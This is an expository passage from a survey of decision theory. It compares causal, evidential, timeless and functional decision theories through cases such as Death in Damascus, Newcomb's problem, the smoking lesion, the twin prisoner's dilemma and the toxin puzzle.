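The objection to CDT relies on the first row, where shooting looks better than doing nothing. Yet most people who would shoot have the lesion, so an agent who shoots should expect a disaster. Joyce answers that the first row leaves out available evidence. Once the agent notices that she is inclined to shoot, she should think the lesion more likely, which makes shooting look worse. If the conditional probabilities in the table stay fixed, she settles on a probability of about 0.32 that she will shoot, where both acts are worth 0.

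This answers the charge that CDT *requires* her to shoot, but Joyce's account still permits it. Anyone who thinks she plainly should not shoot will find this too weak. The approach does better with the psychopath button. Because the agent strongly prefers to live, her deliberation ends with her nearly certain that she will not press it. Soares and Levinstein, who reject CDT, concede that this is close to the right answer.

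### A coin that Death cannot predict

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed adds a third option to Death in Damascus. Suppose the journey is now free, and a merchant offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, which she can use to choose her city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. He is certain to find her if she refuses, but she has an even chance of survival if she buys it.

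Under CDT, it seems she should refuse the coin. Wherever Death is, the coin gives her a 50% chance of going to the other city, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $499,999. Staying is worth (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing *s* × $1,000,000, where *s* is now her probability that Death will be in Damascus. One of these is always at least $500,000. So she prefers one of the cities to the coin, although she knows that Death finds everyone who refuses it. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse it.

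Schwarz replies to Ahmed's paper *Dicing with death* in a blog post of the same title. He points out that an agent whose deliberation leaves her evenly balanced between the cities still has to go to one of them. Something other than her reasoning must break the tie, and this process looks random to her. Ahmed assumes that Death can predict how the tie will break but not how the coin will land. Schwarz calculates the average payoffs for all four possibilities, with survival worth 10, death worth 0 and a fee of *d* for the coin.

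| What Death can predict | Average payoff under CDT | Average payoff under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. Schwarz argues that even there CDT doesn't advise the agent to remain undecided. If Death can predict how the tie will break, being undecided means certain death, and by the agent's own calculation at least one act is better. She can't settle on a city, because the other would then look better. She can't settle on the coin either, because if she were certain to use it, Death's location would no longer reflect a prediction of her destination, and she could go straight to one of the cities and save the fee. CDT therefore recommends nothing, because no state of mind is stable.

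Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. In his example, the agent loses her arms if she uses the coin. If she is confident that she will use it, she should notice that going straight to Aleppo would give her a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact. People may favour the coin only because they assume that some option must be rational and see that going straight to either city isn't.

He also suggests that a further rule might rank the unstable states by their expected utility. Deciding to use the coin would then rank highest, which is Ahmed's answer. But the state of having decided to stay would be worth nothing because the agent would then expect Death in Damascus, and this is how EDT values staying. The same ranking would favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist can use it only where no stable state exists, and she needs a reason for that restriction.

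### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Nobody profits from the agent's reasoning in the Death cases. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits from a buyer who follows causal decision theory. He offers two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday he put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe his prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she cannot randomize her choice in a way he can't predict.

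Whichever box she buys contains $3 with probability 0.25. The seller therefore gains $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, and the buyer loses the same amount, whereas an evidentialist would not buy a box and would keep her dollar.

A causal decision theorist evaluates each option using the probabilities she had before taking her own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy nothing, the first box or the second box, respectively. The first box contains money unless he predicted she would buy it, so it is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂. Likewise, the second box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and buying the corresponding box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. She therefore buys a box, but once she has paid, she agrees with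 the seller that it was a bad purchase.

The buyer in this case loses money only on average, and the two sides disagree about which averages matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. She can't bind herself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, and she knows that she will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She could have kept all her money by declining both offers. She loses the $0.20 even if the strong thesis is true, because on Monday the purchase is a later choice, which even Levi allows her to predict.

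The seller needs only a slight advantage in predicting the buyer, even though causalists might object that a good enough reasoner is unpredictable. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes and still profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict its choice perfectly.

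The buyer would earn $0.50 on average if she tossed a coin to choose between the boxes. But under CDT, at least one box always looks at least as good to her as the coin. The seller can also change the terms so that he empties both boxes if he sees her randomise. Tossing the coin would then lose her money, so she would go back to picking a box. Ratifiability doesn't help either. If she is certain that she will take one box, the other looks better, and if she is certain that she will take neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better.

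A causalist could instead accept the Monday payment as an ordinary change of perspective. In Newcomb's problem, before the predictor examines her, she would pay to commit herself to taking one box. Afterwards she would take both, because she can no longer influence the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday. The only change is that Tuesday's choice has become her present one. She could avoid the sure loss if she followed the plan on Tuesday that she would have chosen on Monday, but this wouldn't help her when the seller makes only the Tuesday offer.

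In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon appeals to risk aversion in response to the Frustrater, a closely related case by the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A cautious buyer could decline the seller's original offer, since she may see only an even chance of gaining $2 against an even chance of losing $1. But a more accurate seller can afford a larger prize. If he is right 95% of the time, he can offer $19 and still make $0.05 on average, while the buyer sees at least an even chance of gaining $18 at the risk of $1. She would have to be extremely cautious to refuse. Solomon also grants that it is still an open problem how causalists should respond to pure instability.

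### Preparing for the worst

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another repair that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities for each of the seller's possible predictions, instead of a single one, and judge each option by the least favourable probabilities. For either box, these are the probabilities she would have if she were certain to buy it, and they make buying it worth −$0.25. Declining is worth $0 whatever the probabilities, so she declines.

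The same rule gives the critics' answers in the other cases. In Death in Damascus, staying is worth $0 at worst and fleeing is worth −$1,000 at worst, so the agent stays. The random coin is worth $499,999 wherever Death is, while either city could be worth nothing, so she buys the coin. Shooting at Alfred could be worth −16.7, so she does not shoot. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes. The rule is also compatible with Spohn's and Levi's views, since an agent can use it without assigning definite probabilities to her own acts.

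The drawback is that an agent who follows the rule treats every predictor as an adversary. Suppose a generous seller charges $1 for each box, puts $3 in the box he expects the buyer to take, and leaves the other empty. If he is right 75% of the time, anyone who buys a box gains $1.25 on average. An agent who deliberates until she reaches a stable point can settle on one of the boxes and make this average profit. An agent who prepares for the worst buys neither, because for each box she considers the possibility that the seller expected her to take the other one.

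Soares and Levinstein present a case that this kind of caution cannot solve. The agent values survival at $1,000. She can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death again predicts perfectly where she will be. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Olympus |
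|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death goes, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing, as does the worst-case rule. Yet an agent who climbs ends up with $500, while one who goes to either city ends up with nothing. A causal decision theorist can reply that this is Newcomb's problem again, with climbing in place of taking one box. Someone who takes both boxes because the contents are already settled has the same reason not to climb.

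## Timeless and functional decision theory: intervening on a computation

A causal decision theorist refuses to climb Olympus because she varies her act while holding Death's location fixed. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), keep her method of setting a variable and following the causal arrows out of it, but they set the output of the agent's computation instead of the act. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) argued that the usual causal graphs leave out this output, and that an agent who faces a good predictor should intervene on it.

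### Two calculators and a missing variable

The argument starts from the *Markov condition* on causal graphs. The value of each node depends on the nodes with arrows into it and on background factors that the graph doesn't show. The condition requires these factors to be independent of one another. So if two variables are correlated, the graph must show either that one affects the other or that something else affects both.

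Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. A graph that shows only the two local dice and the two totals wrongly implies that the totals are independent. A total of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope contains at least a 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. Adding a node for the original die, with an arrow to each total, corrects the graph. Once an observer knows the number in the envelopes, she can learn nothing more about one total from the other.

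Two calculators now take the place of the helpers, and both are about to work out 678 × 987. An observer has inspected them transistor by transistor but hasn't done the multiplication herself. She learns from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a probability of one half. The calculators will display their results so close together in time that no signal could pass between them.

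She can't explain the correlation by adding a node for a shared physical cause, such as a factory that made both calculators. She has already inspected the calculators, so knowing where they came from wouldn't help her predict what they will display. A graph with only physical nodes therefore makes the displays independent. It gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168.

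Nobody would bet on that basis. Yudkowsky points out that someone might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168, but would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen. Complete knowledge of the physical starting conditions removes the correlation between dice, but not the one between the calculators, because the bettor is uncertain about what follows from facts they already have.

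His solution is a *logical node*, a variable that stands for the result of 678 × 987 and has an arrow to each display. The observer gives each possible result a probability of one half and expects the displays to match. If she learns the result, perhaps from a third calculator, her remaining doubts about the two displays are independent, so the graph now satisfies the Markov condition. For example, a cosmic ray that strikes one calculator has no bearing on the other.

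Yudkowsky argues that anyone who has to choose between bets on a product needs something that works like a probability, though some statisticians would object that a fixed number has none. He defends the graph by claiming only that uncertainty about a computation behaves in some ways like uncertainty about a cause, and he denies that arithmetic is a force acting on calculator screens. His claim is enough for predicting what the calculators will display. It may not be enough for making a decision, because an agent who deliberates with a logical node has to suppose that the computation has a different result, rather than find out what the result is.

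### The agent's decision as a logical node

Yudkowsky also proposes that the agent represent her own decision as the output of a computation. Decisions have causes, but she needs a logical node only if more than one physical process carries out the computation.

In his example, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy him at 7 a.m. and present the copy with Newcomb's problem. They put the million in the opaque box if the copy takes one box, and leave it empty otherwise. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who knows Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. may not know what he will choose, but she expects him and his copy to choose alike. As with the two calculators, she therefore needs a node in her graph for the output of Andy's computation. One arrow runs from this node to the copy's choice, which determines the contents of the box, and another runs to Andy's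 own choice.

A causal decision theorist watching other people play can use this graph to predict, correctly, that someone who takes one box will find the million in it. When his own turn comes, he deletes the causes of his choice and treats the contents of the box as unrelated to that choice. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious to predict a thousand games with one graph and then choose with another. He also says that the theorist has to imagine the same computation giving different results in two places, which the theorist knows is impossible.

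The first complaint is weak, because changing the graph is what an intervention does. Someone who asks what would happen if she wetted the pavement also ignores the usual causes of wet pavements. The second complaint is stronger, but TDT also supposes something impossible. Andy's computation has only one result, and it could no more have another than 678 × 987 could be 669,168. TDT supposes that the computation has a different result in all its instances, while CDT supposes that a single instance departs from the actual result.

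With this graph, an agent can choose as follows:

1. She adds a node for the unknown output of the computation she is now carrying out. She draws arrows from it to her own act and to everything else that carries out or accurately predicts the same computation.
2. She fills in the inputs that she knows, such as her beliefs, her goals and what she has observed. These specify which computation it is, just as 678 and 987 turn the general method of multiplication into one particular sum.
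3. She sets the node to one of her options, updates everything downstream and calculates the expected utility. She then does the same for her other options.
4. She outputs the option with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky adds steps related to ratifiability, but the core of his procedure is to return the output on which the world has the greatest expected utility. He describes this as conditioning on the output. Conditioning on a node with no arrows into it is equivalent to intervening on it, because the node has no causes for its value to be evidence about.

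A predictor doesn't have to run a copy of the agent. Gauss is said to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 as a schoolboy without adding them one by one, and his shortcut had to give the same answer, 5,050. If a predictor's shortcut provably gives the same result as the agent's computation, a single node can represent both. For a predictor who is very accurate but not perfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and allows for a small chance of error. He reasons that changing the computation would change the forecast, but not the other way around. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc.

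### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this approach into FDT. An agent following FDT chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best results, whereas an agent following CDT chooses the act that would have the best effects. They treat the decision function as a fixed rule that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act.

They call the relation between this function and the things that reflect it *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on it, as two working calculators do when both add 6,288 and 1,048. The systems need no shared history, so if humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe had each invented arithmetic, their calculators would still both give 7,336. Similarly, a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function if she has an accurate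 model of the agent, even if she represents the agent's reasoning in a different form. If her model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still exists.

Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively, because a different display would have led to different notes. A coincidence doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

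An agent could ask what would happen if she used a different function, to avoid supposing that her own function has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has modelled her actual function, so if she imagines replacing it only in herself, the forecast stays the same. To preserve the predictor's accuracy, she has to imagine that everyone who models her function also gets the new output. She is then supposing that her actual function has a different output, which is what she wanted to avoid.

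### A formula that contains its own name

The two theories have similar formulas. Let V be the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G her graph and *x* her observations. CDT's rule is

CDT(P, G, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do(Act = *a*), *x*)

"Argmax over *a*" means the act *a* for which the expression that follows is greatest. FDT's rule is

FDT(P, G, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

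In FDT, as Soares and Levinstein describe it, the agent intervenes on her function's output instead of her physical act. Under CDT she conditions on her observations *x*, whereas under FDT *x* helps to determine which node she sets. This difference matters when she can see what the predictor has done, as in a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes.

FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, but the agent can start the calculation without knowing its result. On the left, FDT(P, G, *x*) is the act she is trying to find. Inside the do-operator, it is the *name* of a variable in her model, which Yudkowsky and Soares mark by underlining P, G and *x*. She can use the name without knowing the value, just as she can write "the sum of 6,288 and 1,048" before adding the numbers. She doesn't have to run the function to find the value either, because the intervention supplies it. With two options,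 the calculation ends once she has set the variable to each one and worked out the consequences.

The name refers to P and G, which are parts of the model that contains it. If the model had to include a full copy of itself, that copy would need another copy, and so on. Kleene's theorem shows that a full copy isn't necessary, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text instead of the text itself. Programmers call this technique *quining*.

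For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would update the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which some logical sentence is true, but they don't know how to define it when the sentence is false. They instead require the graph G to specify how changing a function's output would affect everything else, so the agent needs to know the logical connections in her world as well as the causal ones. Judea Pearl has described how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and in all their examples they draw the arrows themselves. The formula can be used to work out what follows if a forecast depends on the agent's decision function, but not to establish that it does.

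### Newcomb's problem under FDT

FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem replaces the agent's predisposition in CDT's graph with the output of her decision function. Under CDT she intervenes on her act, and the only arrow from it leads to her winnings. Under FDT she intervenes on the output, which affects both her act and the forecast.

Setting the output to "one box" makes her take one box and gives a probability of 0.99 that it is full. Setting it to "both boxes" makes her take both and gives a probability of 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures through different reasoning. An evidentialist supposes that she takes one box, infers what kind of agent she is, and infers from this what the predictor forecast. Under FDT, the agent supposes that her function outputs "one box" and works forwards to the act and the forecast. The results match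 because, in this graph, her act always matches her function's output, so learning the act is equivalent to learning the output, and no arrow runs into the output, so learning it is equivalent to setting it. If something else also influenced her act, learning what she did could give her information that setting the output would not, and the figures could differ.

The theories also differ when she is certain that she will take one box. An evidentialist then has no alternative to compare that choice with, but an agent who follows FDT can still set the node to "both boxes" and calculate that taking both would be worth $11,000.

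This agent expects to take one box, so she is 99% confident that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to switch to both boxes for the extra $1,000, because she can't suppose that she takes both and keep the rest of the scenario unchanged. For her to take both, her function would have to output "both boxes", and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. When she imagines a different output, she still assumes that the forecast reflects what her function outputs, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

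A causalist will say that two-boxing is still better whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares compare holding the forecast fixed to asking what would happen if a working calculator displayed 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remained 7,336. Two-boxing is not dominant under their own definition of dominance, which holds fixed the connection between function and forecast. But dominance depends on what the agent holds fixed, so, as they acknowledge, neither its causalist version nor theirs provides independent support for the corresponding decision theory, CDT or FDT.

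### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The twin prisoner's dilemma involves no forecast, so the logical arrows are easier to defend. In CDT's graph, each prisoner's act has an arrow to the payoffs but none to the other prisoner's act, so the agent defects for the same reason she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In FDT's graph, arrows run from one decision function to both acts. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both prisoners cooperate, and the agent receives $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, and she receives $1,000. She therefore cooperates, but not out of concern for her twin or because she thinks she can influence what happens in the other room. She doesn't consider the two outcomes in which the prisoners act differently, because in them one function would have two outputs.

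The same reasoning extends to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all follow CDT and know it, none of them votes unless they already expect the other nine to. If they all follow FDT and know it, each recognises that the others reason as she does, so she votes. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the idea to a single person. Someone who hates exercise but wants to be fit can treat this week's decision about going to the gym as the same decision she will face next week, if nothing relevant has changed.

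The theory is incomplete, however, because real people and real weeks are never exactly alike. Soares and Levinstein say that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Without one, the agent knows what to do if her fellow prisoner is an exact twin, but if the other prisoner is only similar to her, she doesn't know whether to draw an arrow to that prisoner's choice or how strong to make it.

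### Why the lesion doesn't respond

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor studies her, but she would refuse to bind herself to not smoking, because that would do nothing for her health. So even by her standards, the problems differ in at least one relevant way. But the commitment to one-box causes the prediction, so she can accept the argument and still take both boxes once the predictor has left.

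FDT explains the difference by the arrows in the graph. To draw them, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say how the lesion makes people smoke. In their version, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, while people without it dislike smoking slightly (at a cost of $1). Preferences are among the inputs to a decision function, so there are two functions, one for each set of preferences. The lesion determines which one controls a person's act. The agent can't tell by introspection which one she is running.

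The lesion can't change what either function outputs. Soares and Levinstein explain that fixing a function's inputs also fixes its output, so no arrow can run from the lesion to the function's node. No arrow runs the other way either, because neither the lesion nor the cancer involves working out what the agent will decide. The lesion and the function both have arrows to the act.

Suppose again that half the population has the lesion, and that people without it would not smoke. A person with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, which is worth $10,000, and a person without it has a 99% chance, which is worth $990,000. The agent sets the output of the function that has a taste for smoking:

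Smoke: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500

Abstain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

The probability of the lesion is 0.5 in both calculations, so she smokes. The advantage of smoking is $500, half what it was under CDT, because this function controls her act only if she has the lesion.

| Problem | What the act affects in CDT's graph | What the function's output affects in FDT's graph |
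|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The agent's winnings | Her act and the forecast, and so the contents of the box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | The payoffs | Her act and her twin's act, and so the payoffs |
| Smoking lesion | The pleasure of smoking | Her act, and so the pleasure of smoking |

Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion using a different example, which he chose because smoking really does cause cancer. In it, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also to die of throat abscesses, though gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. He supposes that all carriers use one decision procedure, whose output is to chew gum, and that everyone else uses another, whose output is not to.

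An evidentialist in this population thinks that if she avoided gum, she would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky replies that if she is a carrier, she is imagining that her procedure gives one answer in her case and a different answer in every other carrier, which is the same mistake he finds in two-boxers. If the procedure had the opposite output, all the carriers would avoid gum, more of them would die, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. He can use one principle, that a computation has the same result everywhere, to recommend both one-boxing and chewing gum. But the principle applies to the gum case only because he assumes that the carriers share a procedure, which the usual versions of the problem don't specify.

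### Too many correlations or too few

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT keeps too many correlations and CDT too few. When an evidentialist supposes that she acts differently, she keeps every correlation between her act and the world, even those that would not hold if she did. A causalist keeps only the correlations that her act causes. An agent who follows FDT also keeps those that exist because something else computes or accurately models her decision function.

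XOR blackmail shows the difference most clearly, since an agent refuses to pay under both FDT and CDT, but for different reasons. A causalist who has received the letter and refused thinks that if she had paid, she would have lost another $1,000 and still had termites. But the letter would then have been false, although the predictor never errs or lies. An agent who follows FDT thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter. The output of her decision function affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites, so she has no reason to pay. An evidentialist pays because she also takes into account the correlation between paying and having a sound house.

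In the Olympus case, the causalist loses money because she ignores a correlation. An FDT agent treats Death's location as depending on her choice, so she climbs. An evidentialist climbs too, but Soares and Levinstein think she does so for the wrong reason, because she would treat an accidental correlation the same way.

This diagnosis describes the three theories well. As an argument for FDT, it depends on having the right arrows, and two other cases show how much they matter. One is the choice of whether to shoot the despot Alfred, in which one person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Soares and Levinstein say that the case leaves out how the lesion and the decision function jointly produce the act. They suppose that some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever their decision function outputs, and that the lesion affects which of these they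 do. The function controls everyone else, and it is equally likely to control people with and without the lesion. If *y* is the probability of acting automatically, shooting adds

(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − *y*)

to the expected utility, so FDT recommends shooting. Critics objected to CDT because it seemed to give this advice. Soares and Levinstein answer that people who shoot may do worse on average, but only because of factors that the function doesn't control. Causalists say much the same about two-boxers and their smaller winnings. The advice also depends on the assumption that the function is equally likely to control both groups. If it controlled people with the lesion more than a third more often than people without it, shooting would have a negative expected utility and FDT would advise against it.

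In the other case, a button kills all psychopaths. Soares and Levinstein draw an arrow from the decision function to being a psychopath, because a psychopath just is someone who would do certain things in certain circumstances. Setting the output to "press" therefore makes the agent a psychopath, so she doesn't press the button. They acknowledge that one could instead model psychopathy like the lesion in Alfred's would-be assassin, as a condition that partly controls what people do. The arrow from the function to psychopathy would then disappear, and the agent would lose this reason not to press the button.

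## Intervening on a disposition or a policy

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs arrows that run from a computation to physical events. A causal decision theorist who distrusts such arrows may still be able to justify taking one box. The predictor studies something in the agent that will later produce her act, such as a state of mind or a settled way of responding to what she sees. This physical state causes both the forecast and the act. If choosing means setting that state, ordinary causal reasoning is enough to justify one-boxing.

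### The decision as a common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues in this way that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain their smaller winnings by saying they can do nothing about a predictor who rewards irrationality, but he had come to find this answer self-pitying.

Spohn's argument separates acts from decisions. An *action node* stands for what the agent does, such as picking up one box. A *decision node* stands for the whole state of mind behind the act, meaning her beliefs, desires and the intention they lead to. He calls a graph with decision nodes *reflexive* because an agent who uses it reflects on the causes of her own acts.

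He thinks his point is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device called a cerebroscope reads her intention, and the money depends only on the reading, so she can keep it without drinking the toxin. At noon she will have no reason to drink. Since she knows this in advance, it seems she cannot form the intention.

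If she leaves the decision until noon, drinking can only make her ill. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. In the reflexive graph for an early decision, one arrow runs from the decision node to the cerebroscope's reading and another to the act. Deciding to drink therefore causes both the reward and the illness. The reward outweighs the illness, so she decides to drink. At noon she drinks without deliberating again, because on Spohn's account being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

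His graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape, with the forecast in place of the reading. Deciding on one box makes the million likely, so it is worth far more than deciding on both. Every arrow in the graph is an ordinary causal one that runs forward in time.

Ellery Eells had also drawn a graph with a node for the decision, but he reached the opposite conclusion. In his graph, an unknown factor influences both the forecast and the decision that produces the agent's act. As in his tickle defence, what the agent knows about her own state of mind screens off that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown factor and makes the decision the common cause of the forecast and the act.

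This also lets Spohn distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Like other causalists, he advises an agent to smoke if a gene causes both cancer and her desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he says she should not even have the desire, and so should not smoke. He compares Newcomb's problem to this second case because the agent's state of mind causes the prediction.

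### What happens when the decision node is left out

The usual graphs of Newcomb's problem have no decision node, so Spohn has to explain how his graph relates to them. Removing a common cause from a graph leaves its effects correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Under his general rule, this arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the forecast to the act. An agent who intervenes on her act deletes this arrow, so she takes both boxes after all.

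Spohn therefore makes an exception for decision nodes. When he removes one, he draws arrows from the act to the decision's other effects, even if those effects came before the act. The smaller graph then has an arrow from the act to the forecast, so it recommends one-boxing. He regards this arrow as the trace of a common cause and denies that it represents backward causation. He makes the exception because he thinks the timing of the other effects doesn't affect the causal structure, so the graph should treat earlier and later effects alike.

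A critic can agree that the two cases deserve the same treatment and leave out the arrow in both. Suppose that someone blushes after telling a lie, and that the decision to lie causes the blush but the lie itself does not. An arrow from the lie to the blush would be as misleading as one that ran backwards in time. The smaller graph therefore adds no support for one-boxing. The argument depends on the claim that the agent chooses by setting the decision node.

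### Deciding too late

The obvious objection is that the agent in Newcomb's problem no longer controls the state that the predictor examined. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks the agent to decide in advance, but the agent in Newcomb's problem usually learns about the boxes only when she is standing in front of them. The prediction has already been made by then, so her decision cannot cause it.

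Spohn raises this objection himself. He answers that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, even if she begins to deliberate only in front of the boxes. Her deliberation then uncovers the commitment. He says that people likewise hold many beliefs they have never considered, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa. The predictor could have noticed the agent's consistent rationality and inferred what she would do. Spohn admits that a commitment to something she has never thought about sounds strange, and that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of the toxin puzzle.

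Spohn's answer explains how the forecast could depend on an earlier state of the agent, but not how she can choose that state now. If she discovers that she was always committed to taking both boxes, seeing that the other commitment would have been better doesn't help her. A causalist who holds the past fixed has no reason to exempt her own past mental states. Spohn can say that a rational agent never makes this discovery, because being rational includes being committed to one box. But a causalist can agree that the commitment was worth having when the predictor came and still take both boxes now.

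### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes her pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. This penalty is larger than the $1,000 she would gain by taking both, so after signing she takes one box. If the offer comes before the prediction, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends signing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she then expects $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000 instead of $11,000. If the offer comes after the prediction, CDT recommends refusing it. An evidentialist never needs the contract, since she expects to take one box anyway.

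Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a rule that would save the causalist her $300,000. He starts from a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They described cases in which the theory leads agents to disaster through a series of choices, but only if the agents cannot bind themselves in advance, and argued that such disasters don't count against a theory. Meacham shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

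Under his alternative, the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act. She estimates the probabilities she would have started with, finds the plan with the highest expected utility under them, and does what that plan prescribes for her present situation. She need not have made the plan or had a chance to bind herself. The rule works with either causal or evidential expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a plan to take one box has the higher expected utility of either kind, so she takes one box even though the forecast is already settled.

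The agent's advice to herself now depends on probabilities she may never have assigned. Someone who first hears of the predictor today has to work out what it would have been reasonable to believe before she knew anything about him. Two people in the same situation could reconstruct these beliefs differently and so act differently.

Schwarz puts this theory in the same family as FDT and Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". In all of them, the agent judges an act by whether agents who do well are disposed to perform it. A post on LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai published his updateless theory, proposes a different name for such ideas because they may not be decision theories. The post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, gives the example of a near-perfect predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. An unpaid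 threat would leave him slightly worse off, so he makes it only if he predicts that she will pay. Everyone agrees that she should bind herself in advance to refuse, if she can. A causalist could therefore accept the whole theory as advice about commitments and still pay if she is threatened and has not committed herself to refusing.

A causalist does not get a new answer by choosing a plan, if that means intervening on all her future acts at once. Everitt and colleagues prove that her expectations about what she will observe next are the same as if she had intervened only on her next act. Each intervention cuts the arrows into an act, so even a complete list of her acts has no connection to anything a predictor learned beforehand. To get a different answer, she has to intervene on something that produces her acts and that the predictor could have examined. In the version of CDT often called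 *policy-CDT*, this is her policy, or *decision rule*.

### Two full boxes and a ride out of the desert

Choosing a rule matters most when the agent sees the result of the forecast before she acts. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecasts that she will leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing that both boxes are full*. She sees that both are full.

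A causalist takes both boxes, and so does an evidentialist. The evidentialist took one box in the original problem only because her choice was evidence about its contents. Now that she can see the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to her and taking both is worth $1,001,000. But an agent who reasons this way will rarely see a full box, because the predictor can foresee what she would do.

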